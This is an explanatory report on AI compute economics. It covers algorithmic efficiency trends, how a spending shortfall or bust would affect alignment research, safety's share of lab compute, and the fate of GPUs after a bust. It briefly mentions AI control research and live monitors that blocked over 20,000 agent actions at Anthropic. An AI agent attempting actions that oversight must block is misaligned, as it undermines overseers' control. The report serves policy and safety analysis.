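In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been falling about threefold a year. They put the total reduction over 2012–2023 at 22,000-fold.

A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

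C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Like Whitfill and colleagues, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family, using three generations of Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

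The plausible range for the yearly gain is wide, from 1 to 50 times, mostly because k is hard to estimate. A lower k means extra compute helped less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The estimate is fourfold using only Llama 2 and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI in February 2026 was tenfold, including improvements made after the main training run, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

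These figures all come from a period when leading developers' compute grew every year. They would apply in a compute shortfall only if the gains came from ideas that work equally well on any number of chips.

Better data is the most promising candidate. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year. Researchers with few chips can evidently benefit from well-chosen data. But careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. Most of these collections also draw on the same stock of web pages.

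### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the rest depends on scale. They removed improvements one by one from a small modern language model to measure how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, which left most of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained.

They then compared Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies nearly all current language models, and the LSTM was the leading design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend held up to the amount of compute developers typically used in 2023, the LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much as even a Transformer trained with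 older methods.

Dividing compute better between model size and training text added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured logarithmically. Much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from using more compute, which increased the gains from two earlier inventions.

If training runs stop growing, this kind of gain stops too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect, apparently using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that smaller improvement comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at a fixed scale would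 be much slower in a decade without an invention of that size.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they extrapolated the measured trend across several orders of magnitude of compute to reach their conclusions about 2023. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

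Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Old methods gaining from ever-larger runs don't fully explain this record, since efficiency improved considerably without huge training runs. By Tadepalli's argument, though, the gains still depended partly on a growing supply of chips for experiments.

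### What it costs to find a better method

Many good ideas needed little compute. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

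These numbers underestimate the computing power the research took, because they leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked at scale. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend in hardware continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

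The Transformer shows how Barnett's findings fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors trained it on a single machine with eight chips, but the gains grew enormously as developers scaled it up. A compute shortage might not have prevented the invention, but it would have made the benefits much smaller and perhaps made the idea look like one of many modest improvements.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly whether more thinking can replace missing compute, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and research compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as wages and chip prices changed. An elasticity above one means developers can replace one input with the other fairly easily, and zero means they can't replace it at all.

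Their basic model put the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at 2.58. A second model, which assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, put it at about zero. The difference matters a lot in a severe shortage. Suppose staff and compute start with equal weight, and a developer loses 90% of its research compute but none of its staff. Effective research effort then falls by about 54% with an elasticity of 2.58, and by 90% with an elasticity of zero.

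Neither result is reliable, because the data cover only four companies and rest on the assumption that each always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But research slows in both cases, even when researchers can replace compute easily. For scarcity to speed up efficiency gains, developers would have to redirect a lot of effort from other work.

In the second model, research progress depends on research compute relative to the size of the largest training run. A developer that halved both could still run the same number of near-frontier experiments. An industry-wide shortfall that stopped the largest runs from growing might therefore hurt research less than a shortage at one company trying to match better-supplied rivals.

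Scarcity probably pushes researchers to look for ways to save compute, and they would find useful ones. But there is only weak evidence that they would find them faster than researchers with plenty of compute.

### Who gains when efficiency improves

Efficiency also affects how quickly capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects, adapting an analysis of data efficiency from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020). The access effect makes a given capability cheaper, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets a given budget buy more capability. This applies to the largest budgets too, so the developers with the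 most compute usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

During a boom, leaders also pull ahead by spending more. Suppose efficiency triples every year and everyone learns new methods immediately. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, its effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 12-fold. A follower with a flat budget gets 1.4 times as much compute each year because chips get cheaper, so its effective compute grows 4.2-fold.

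1. The leader reaches a capability that needs 100 times its present effective compute in about 1.9 years.
2. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute matches the leader's present capabilities in about 3.2 years.
3. If the leader's budget also goes flat and its compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, it needs 3.2 years to reach the new capability. The follower still needs 3.2 years to match the old ones.

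The shortfall delays new capabilities by more than a year but doesn't delay the spread of existing ones. The leader still gets everything new first, but its advantage in compute stays at a hundredfold instead of growing. The access effect therefore becomes more important relative to the performance effect. If the shortfall also slowed efficiency gains to 1.9-fold a year, as the experimental-compute view suggests it might, reaching the new capability and catching up to an existing one would each take about 4.7 years.

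An overshoot widens the leader's advantage. If the extra experiments make efficiency improve faster, the overshoot also helps followers catch up with today's models sooner. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders lose their advantage where better performance stops being useful, as happened years ago with reading handwritten digits.

### How long a limit on compute lasts

The same arithmetic shows roughly how long a limit on compute can keep a capability out of reach. The table shows how long an actor with a hundredth of the compute the capability needs today would have to wait, under different estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency.

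| Source of estimate | Yearly gain | Wait if the actor's compute is fixed | Wait if it grows 1.4-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Forethought, training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 4.7 years |
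| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years | 5.8 years |

The faster rates describe leading models, whose developers kept adding compute. An actor stuck with little compute would miss the gains that appear only at scale, so its wait would probably be closer to those in the lower rows. Forethought likewise concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than a steady threefold gain implies. It also expects growing compute to make it harder to hold back better methods on purpose. As runs get larger, even a clumsy version of a method that works well at scale becomes easier to notice.

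Followers could make the wait much shorter by distilling a leading model that they can query, downloading one if its developer publishes the parameters, or stealing one. Secrecy lengthens the wait, and Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers were already publishing much less about their methods.

The starting gap may also be smaller than a hundredfold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train near-frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. A commenter points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models, and that the most capable ones may have used more.

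## Would a slowdown give alignment research useful extra time?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A spending shortfall or a bust would probably give researchers more time before AI systems reach a given capability. But researchers also need colleagues, money, compute and capable models to study, and a slowdown would threaten several of these.

| Input | In a shortfall | In a bust |
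| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar time | Increases | Increases, unless surviving developers keep up their growth |
| People | Capability researchers become easier to recruit | Layoffs free some researchers but may also hit safety teams |
| Money | Grows more slowly | Falls, both at developers and among donors |
| Compute | Grows more slowly | Falls at struggling developers, may become cheap elsewhere |
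| Access to capable models | Existing models stay current for longer, new ones come later | The same, but failing developers may also end outsiders' access |

An overshoot would do roughly the reverse, bringing more money and compute but less time.

### What researchers could do with more time

Some alignment research has to happen in order. Researchers find a failure in a model, work out its cause, train a fix and check whether the fix holds up. A larger staff can run more of these projects at once, but they can't test a fix for a failure before someone has found it. If the whole cycle takes four months and a developer releases a new generation of models every six months, researchers complete one cycle per generation. If releases come a year apart, they complete three, and the third can build on the first two.

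Time for alignment research has become scarcer. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled since late 2025, so a shortfall that halved it would only restore the earlier pace. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. If that is right, a shortfall starting in 2028 would come too late to help anyone prepare.

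Outside institutions could also benefit from extra time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced on November 16, 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. These organizations are still working out what to examine, how to settle disputes and when to publish, so they would be better prepared if the next few generations of models came more slowly.

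A slowdown might also free researchers to work on alignment. Developers that can afford fewer experiments would have less work for capability researchers, many of whom have the skills alignment research needs. But someone would have to pay them to do alignment research, and the stronger AI companies would be trying to hire them too.

### Problems that appear only in later models

Extra time is less useful if the models that researchers most need to study don't exist yet. Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research requires close contact with the most capable models of the day. This view is convenient for a company that builds such models, but Anthropic's recent experience gives it some support.

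Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These figures are rough because Claude did the grading, but the change is large. If capabilities had stopped improving in February, researchers would have had almost no examples of AI-led research to study, despite having plenty of time.

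By August, safety researchers had a lot of material to study. That month, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked over 20,000 actions by its agents, or about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions they made. A delay starting in August would therefore have been more useful for learning to oversee AI researchers than an equally long delay starting in February.

### Safety's share of compute

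In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other research inputs.

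Safety research received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20. IT之家 gives several reasons why this figure may understate the company's safety effort:

- Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research.
- The figure leaves out safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use.
- Safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so 6% of the compute could support a much larger share of the staff.

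It also covers only one week, and a single large training run could change the percentage a good deal.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Only the first reading implies that safety researchers rely on AI agents more than their colleagues do, in which case a compute shortage would leave them with less AI labour as well as fewer experiments.

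OpenAI's closest figure to Anthropic's 6% measures the compute used to monitor models at work. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) covers new monitoring that the company introduced in August, when it also paused some frontier training. With a 20% overhead, monitoring takes about a sixth of the combined total (0.2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17%). Anthropic's 6% leaves out much of this kind of monitoring, so the two figures don't show which company does more for safety.

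A fair comparison would need a shared definition of safety compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. In its invented example of a company's accounts, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, so other research gets about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's share. Dean and Larsen admit the boundary has many edge cases. A company under financial pressure could keep its reported safety percentage up by relabelling projects.

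Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that was for research and development, and less than a third was for serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If two thirds of that went to research, and 6% of that research compute went to safety, as in July, safety research used about $400 million of compute in three months.

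If safety research keeps a constant share of a company's compute, its compute budget grows as fast as the company's, which You estimates at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A shortfall would slow that growth. A bust could do more damage. Downing reports that Claude brings in enough to cover the cost of serving it, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep serving customers if investors withdrew. Research, including safety research, would be easier to cut.

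Anthropic has signed about $800 billion of chip contracts. If customers left during a bust while those contracts stayed in force, the company might have more chips than it could use commercially. Safety researchers could then get extra compute, at least until the company ran out of money to pay its suppliers.

### Safety staff when companies cut costs

No leading AI developer has yet gone through an AI bust, so the evidence on staffing comes from other kinds of cuts. In early 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which a reorganization had already reduced from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft's general cost-cutting reached this safety-related team even though its spending on AI was rising and it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. But the team worked on the risks of Microsoft's products rather than on alignment, and the company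 kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

In July 2023, during the AI boom, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, so a lack of money doesn't explain the team's difficulty well, and other projects were competing for the same chips.

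Anthropic has loosened its responsible scaling policy to compete with other developers, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization. The change also came while money was plentiful. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, described the original policy as a promise to stop building models whose capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

These cases suggest that rising spending doesn't guarantee that safety work is secure. A bust could also harm it, because a developer losing revenue would have the same rivals and less money. It might rush out products to bring in cash, leaving less time for testing. Safety teams have some commercial protection because business customers want reliable models and regulators may require tests, but staff working on problems that today's customers never encounter have less.

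Outsiders might not notice cuts to safety research for some time. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share from the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that DeepMind's list of papers isn't directly comparable with the other two companies' blog posts. A team's last papers can also come out months after it loses its budget.

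### Donors who own AI shares

Much alignment research outside companies depends on donations, and some of the biggest donors made their money in technology. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long been one of the field's largest funders. Other donors hold stakes in Anthropic. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce grants while developers are cutting their own safety budgets.

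Suppose a foundation keeps half its money in AI shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year. In a bust, AI shares fall 60% and its other investments fall 20%. Its assets shrink by 40%, and at the 5% rate its grants do too. To keep grants level, it would have to give away 8.3% of its remaining assets each year. A 60% fall is plausible, since Nvidia's share price fell by more than half from its peak in both 2018 and 2022.

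The field has lost a major donor suddenly before. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, committed more than $160 million to projects in 2022, some of them in AI safety. It closed when the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients never got the money they had planned on. Funding would probably fall less abruptly in an AI bust, because foundations with diversified investments can draw on savings and donors can hedge. Small organizations with a few months of reserves would still be vulnerable.

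Donors might also leave because they no longer believe in the cause, even if they could still afford to give.

### Armstrong's argument about a bubble

In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written around the end of 2025, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a bubble would mean alignment researchers had more time. His reasoning was that if large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind Claude and ChatGPT, were a quick route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks, there would be no bubble. A bubble would therefore mean that AGI was further away. Researchers might also be able to use LLMs as research tools.

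But he expected them to have fewer resources. Developers had used the dangers of AGI to make their products sound powerful, and after a crash the public might dismiss those dangers as sales talk. Many funders and talented young people would leave the field, and journals would lose interest. He advised researchers to connect their work to harms that AI already causes, cooperate with people in AI ethics, and investigate why language models had fallen short.

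The argument's first step has a weak point, because a crash might not show how far away AGI is. Armstrong defines a bubble as a situation in which AI companies can't earn enough to justify their investment, and he accepts that AI could still transform the economy. For example, cheap open models might force prices down, and investors would then lose money even though the technology worked.

One commenter replied that compute would keep growing even through a crash. They expected models trained around 2029–2031 to use 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best models deployed at the time of the comment, and thought a bubble might reduce that by up to a factor of three. Surviving companies such as Google could hire the failed companies' researchers and take over their nearly finished data centres. The extra time from a bust depends heavily on how fast the survivors can grow their compute afterwards.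 A threefold shortfall amounts to a delay of less than ten months if compute grows fourfold a year, but more than three years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Armstrong argued that bigger models still failed on problems unlike those in their training, and he gave the commenter's scenario a probability of perhaps 20%. Another commenter thought AGI was about ten years away and would most likely come from language models with other methods added. Ten years would leave enough time for investors to become disillusioned before the technology succeeded.

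The commenters also discussed whether a slowdown could improve developers' finances, since a model that stays competitive for longer has more time to earn back its training cost. That could help pay for safety staff. One objection was that Chinese developers could copy leading models within half a year and sell access for little more than the cost of running them. The slowdown would then benefit customers more than safety budgets.

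Later events have contradicted some of Armstrong's evidence. He thought language models were improving only slowly outside coding, but progress sped up in 2026. He also doubted that developers could make money from each customer, but Claude now covers its serving costs. A bust today would be more likely to come from debt and excessive expectations than from models that had stopped improving. His warnings about funding and recruitment also apply to that kind of bust, but his main reason for expecting extra time doesn't.

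### Which research keeps its value if language models stall

After a purely financial bust, developers would keep improving language models, so alignment research on them would stay relevant. The choice of research agenda would matter more if language models stopped improving and something else eventually replaced them.

Research on how particular language models work would lose the most value if other kinds of AI system replaced them. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, consists of findings about specific networks. Some of its methods could carry over to other kinds of neural network, but researchers would have to redo much of the detailed work. Techniques for monitoring a model's written reasoning would be of little use on a system that doesn't reason in words.

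Work on AI control would probably stay useful longer. Control researchers design restrictions and monitoring meant to prevent harm even if an AI system has bad goals. Limits on what an agent can access, and procedures for people to approve its most dangerous actions, don't depend much on how the agent works inside. Better computer security at AI developers would also stay useful. So would theoretical research on goals and decision-making if its assumptions fit future systems, which nobody can check yet.

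If the second commenter is right and AGI comes from language models with additions, much of today's work would survive in altered form. That commenter lists continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it, among the missing abilities. Safety tests before release would be less informative for such a system, because it could change afterwards. Researchers could use a stall to start designing repeated tests before any such system was in wide use.

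People would go on using language models during a stall, so work on deception, manipulation and misuse would still prevent harm. Investigating why the models had fallen short, as Armstrong proposes, would become more valuable, since a good answer would help researchers recognize the next serious route to AGI.

### Useful delay and idle delay

A delay helps only if it lets alignment researchers get more done before the dangerous capability arrives. In the earlier forecasting example, cutting the growth of research compute from fourfold to twofold a year moved a milestone from 3.5 to 7 years away, with compute growing 128-fold by the milestone in both cases.

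If safety research always gets 6% of research compute, its total over the 3.5 years is about 5.5 times what the developer now uses for all its research in a year. Over the 7 years, the total is 11 times that amount, and a safety team of constant size also does twice as many years of work.

The formula for software progress that Tadepalli uses, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rough idea of how cuts would offset the extra time. Applying it to safety research, with the same weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, gives these results:

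| Safety resources during the slowdown | Research completed before the milestone, relative to no slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| No cuts | 2.0 |
| Share of compute halved | 1.46 |
| Staff halved | 1.37 |
| Both halved | 1.0 |
| Both cut by three quarters | 0.5 |

The slowdown would stop helping alignment research if a developer halved both its safety staff and safety's share of compute, and deeper cuts would leave the research worse off than if the boom had continued. The formula comes from capability research, and if safety research needs less compute, staff cuts matter more than the table shows. The comparison also assumes that the safety team wouldn't have grown during a continued boom. If it would have, smaller cuts would cancel the gain.

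The table counts every year of research equally, but years without suitable models to study are less valuable. Some of the extra time from a delay would be wasted if researchers had already learned most of what they could from current models and were waiting for the next ones. It would also be wasted if developers ignored the findings, or if they stockpiled chips and then released several generations of models in quick succession.

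Developers could protect safety research by reserving resources for it in advance, which EconoTimes reports Anthropic has discussed. Reserving a percentage of compute would work in a shortfall, because total compute would still be growing. In a bust, 6% of a shrinking budget could mean fewer experiments every year, so a fixed minimum of compute would protect the research better.

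## What would happen to the chips after a bust?

After a bust, many owners of AI chips would be unable to repay the loans they took out to buy them. Most of those chips would probably keep running under new owners or at lower rents, because running a chip costs much less than buying one. Cheaper chips would help some safety researchers and some people whom regulators worry about, but few newcomers could afford to compete with the largest developers.

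### From a missed payment to a sale

Neoclouds are the most likely to default because they often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave set the pattern in August 2023 with a $2.3 billion loan led by two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) CoreWeave put the chips and its customers' contracts into a separate company, designed to stay out of bankruptcy if CoreWeave failed. Lenders expected to be repaid from the contract revenue, without anyone having to sell used chips.

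Suppose an important customer of a neocloud fails during a bust. The losses would then spread roughly as follows:

1. The neocloud keeps the customer's prepayment, which at CoreWeave is 15–25% of the contract's value, and looks for a new customer.
2. If rents have fallen too far to cover the loan, any company that gave a backstop has to pay. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032.
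3. If there is no backstop, or it is too small, the lenders take over the separate company and its chips. They are mostly banks, private credit funds and insurers.
4. The lenders hire someone to run the chips, sell the whole cluster, or have the machines removed and sold separately.

Some backstops would leave Nvidia with the unwanted compute. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a programme in which Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips for six years if nobody else will. In its example, Nvidia pays an average of $2.36 an hour for a current chip, enough for the neocloud to repay its lenders but not to make a profit. Nvidia could use those chips itself or rent them out at a loss.

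A backstop works only if the company behind it can pay. Friedman's *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem* compares Google's guarantees of neocloud debts to the bond insurers that collapsed in 2008, when claims that were supposed to be independent arrived together. Google and Nvidia have much more money than those insurers did, but a fall in AI demand would hurt their own businesses just as the claims came in.

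Lenders have good reason to keep a cluster running. Nishball and colleagues say lenders typically lend 70–80% of the chips' value. If a neocloud borrows 75% of the purchase price, repays it evenly over five years and defaults after two, it still owes 45% of the purchase price. Data Gravity cites estimates that a running cluster two to three years old sells for 50–70% of its original price, which would cover the debt. If the lender has to remove the machines and sell them quickly, it might get 30–50%, and at the bottom of that range it would lose a third of what it is owed.

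Those estimates come from a market short of chips, and nobody knows how it would handle a large surplus. The broadest public record of used-GPU sales covers only 10,911 units, sold over three years for $26.3 million. The average price was about $2,400, so most were probably old or minor models. CoreWeave's newest loan agreement has no procedure for finding out what its chips would sell for.

### How fast chips lose value

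The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, has the longest useful price history. Data Gravity puts its rent at about $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, the rent was $2.74 in completed deals, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents therefore rose by roughly 60% between October 2025 and October 2026, even though the chip was a year older.

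The earlier 79% fall happened during a spending boom, as supply caught up with demand. Another fall of that size would cut the October 2026 rent to about $0.58. A bust could plausibly cause that, because supply would be high and demand falling.

Companies disagree about how quickly to write off a chip's purchase price. CoreWeave spreads it over six years and Nebius, another neocloud, over four. The investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry argue that chips have an economic life of only two to three years. After three years, a $37,500 chip would be worth $18,750 on CoreWeave's schedule, $9,375 on Nebius's, and nothing if the two investors are right.

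Resale prices in 2026 suggest that chips have a longer useful life than Chanos and Burry expected. *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)* (Les Barclays, 2026) gives rough H100 prices of $35,000–40,000 new, $25,000–30,000 used and $20,000–25,000 if the chip has to be sold within 30 to 90 days. But these prices depend on high rents. Owners have little protection if rents fall, because the exchange operator CME had to postpone the GPU rent futures it hoped to launch in October, as Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

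### When running a chip stops paying

Once someone has bought a chip, its purchase price no longer affects whether it is worth running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Suppose the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that to 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Running the chip then costs about $0.11 an hour in electricity.

Suppose also that space, repairs and staff cost another $0.24, for a total of $0.35. An owner who could avoid all of these costs would shut the site down if rents fell below $0.35. An owner already committed to paying for the building and staff would keep it running until rents approached $0.11. Both owners would still run the chip if rents were $0.50.

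The chip's resale value would fall much faster than its rent. If it has three years of use left and is rented the whole time, it earns $43,000 after running costs at $2 an hour, but only $3,900 at $0.50. A 75% fall in rent therefore removes 91% of the income a buyer would be paying for. Lenders could lose most of their money on chips that were still worth running.

Owners might retire old chips before rents fell that low if power connections were scarce. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an owner with a fixed power supply could earn more by replacing the old ones. After a deep bust, though, there would probably be spare power and few buyers of new chips, so old ones might stay in use longer.

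### Why chips are not like fibre

Optimists often compare the AI boom with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Telecom companies believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year and laid fibre-optic cable to match. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that traffic was only doubling each year, as he recalls in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* After three years, a company that had planned for tenfold growth would have built for 1,000 times the original traffic but received only eight times. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value. Newcomers could then buy fibre very cheaply, and it lasted for decades.

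Fibre costs little to leave in the ground. Much of the expense was digging the ducts, and owners can later pull better cable through them. But a chip loses value even if nobody uses it. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, a new chip in four years will do almost four times as much per dollar. A chip also needs power, cooling and a fast network, and removing it from its cluster cuts it off from that network.

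AI data centres also have fewer alternative uses. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, told Transformer that they are poorly suited to storage, backup and most ordinary computing, and that many are far from users. Distance matters less for language models. One reader pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

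The analogy works better for the buildings and the power supply. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the future value of data centres that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The guarantee covers the buildings and power equipment but excludes Nvidia's own chips. Ari Peskoe, who studies electricity law at Harvard, says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that much of the local power infrastructure would be unnecessary if many data centres closed, but long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances. A developer that resumed building a few years after a bust could put new chips into these sites without waiting for permits and grid connections, so spending could turn into usable compute faster than it does today.

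### What a large training run would cost

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. The table gives the rental cost of runs of different sizes and the number of chips needed to finish in 90 days.

| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $0.50 |
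| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $1.9 million | $1.4 million | $0.35 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $19 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $190 million | $140 million | $35 million |

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. After a severe bust, $35 million might rent enough compute for a final training run of that size, at $0.50 per chip-hour. To produce a comparable model, the renter would also need Anthropic's data and methods. If the final run used only a tenth of the project's compute, the whole project would cost $350 million even at that price.

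The largest run in the table also needs 32,000 chips on one fast network and about 45 megawatts of power. Such runs would remain possible if lenders sold clusters whole, but selling the machines in small lots would spread the chips among many more owners, few of whom could train a large model.

A fourfold price cut makes training more affordable, but better algorithms also lower the cost every year. If they improve efficiency three- to sixfold a year, a fourfold gain takes 9 to 15 months. The bust would therefore let a developer that keeps up with new methods afford a given training run roughly a year earlier than it otherwise could.

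### Who could use cheap chips

Few universities could spend $35 million on one training run, but many could afford $350,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Consortia or public purchases might make larger runs possible.

Safety researchers could benefit even if their funding fell, since much of their work requires experiments on existing models rather than huge training runs. At $2 an hour, a $1 million grant buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 57 chips for a year. If the grant shrank by 40%, as in the earlier example of a foundation that owned AI shares, and rents fell to $0.50 an hour, it would buy 1.2 million chip-hours, enough to run 137 chips for a year. The researchers would have 2.4 times as much compute but less money for salaries, so they might not have enough people to use it.

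Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would gain more from cheap training. Many already have the staff and methods. But those that depend on investors might lose their funding in the same bust, and companies with plenty of cash would bid for the same clusters. According to Transformer, wealthy AI companies could buy compute for cents on the dollar and perhaps speed up their research. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Technology Policy Clinic, argues in the Bulletin that a glut of three-year-old chips wouldn't let newcomers challenge the big technology companies, because those companies could still afford the latest hardware. He is probably right about competition at the frontier, but old chips could still give many more organizations the capabilities that leading models had a year or two earlier.

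Foreign buyers would want the chips too, but export controls could stop some of them from bidding. 9fin reported that bankers were working on a $3–4 billion loan against GPUs for an Indonesian data centre project whose users included Chinese companies that face legal restrictions on buying such chips. If the borrower defaulted, the lenders might be unable to sell the chips to those companies. Lenders facing large losses would have a reason to support looser export rules. Some sellers might not look closely at who was buying, so tracking resold chips would become more important.

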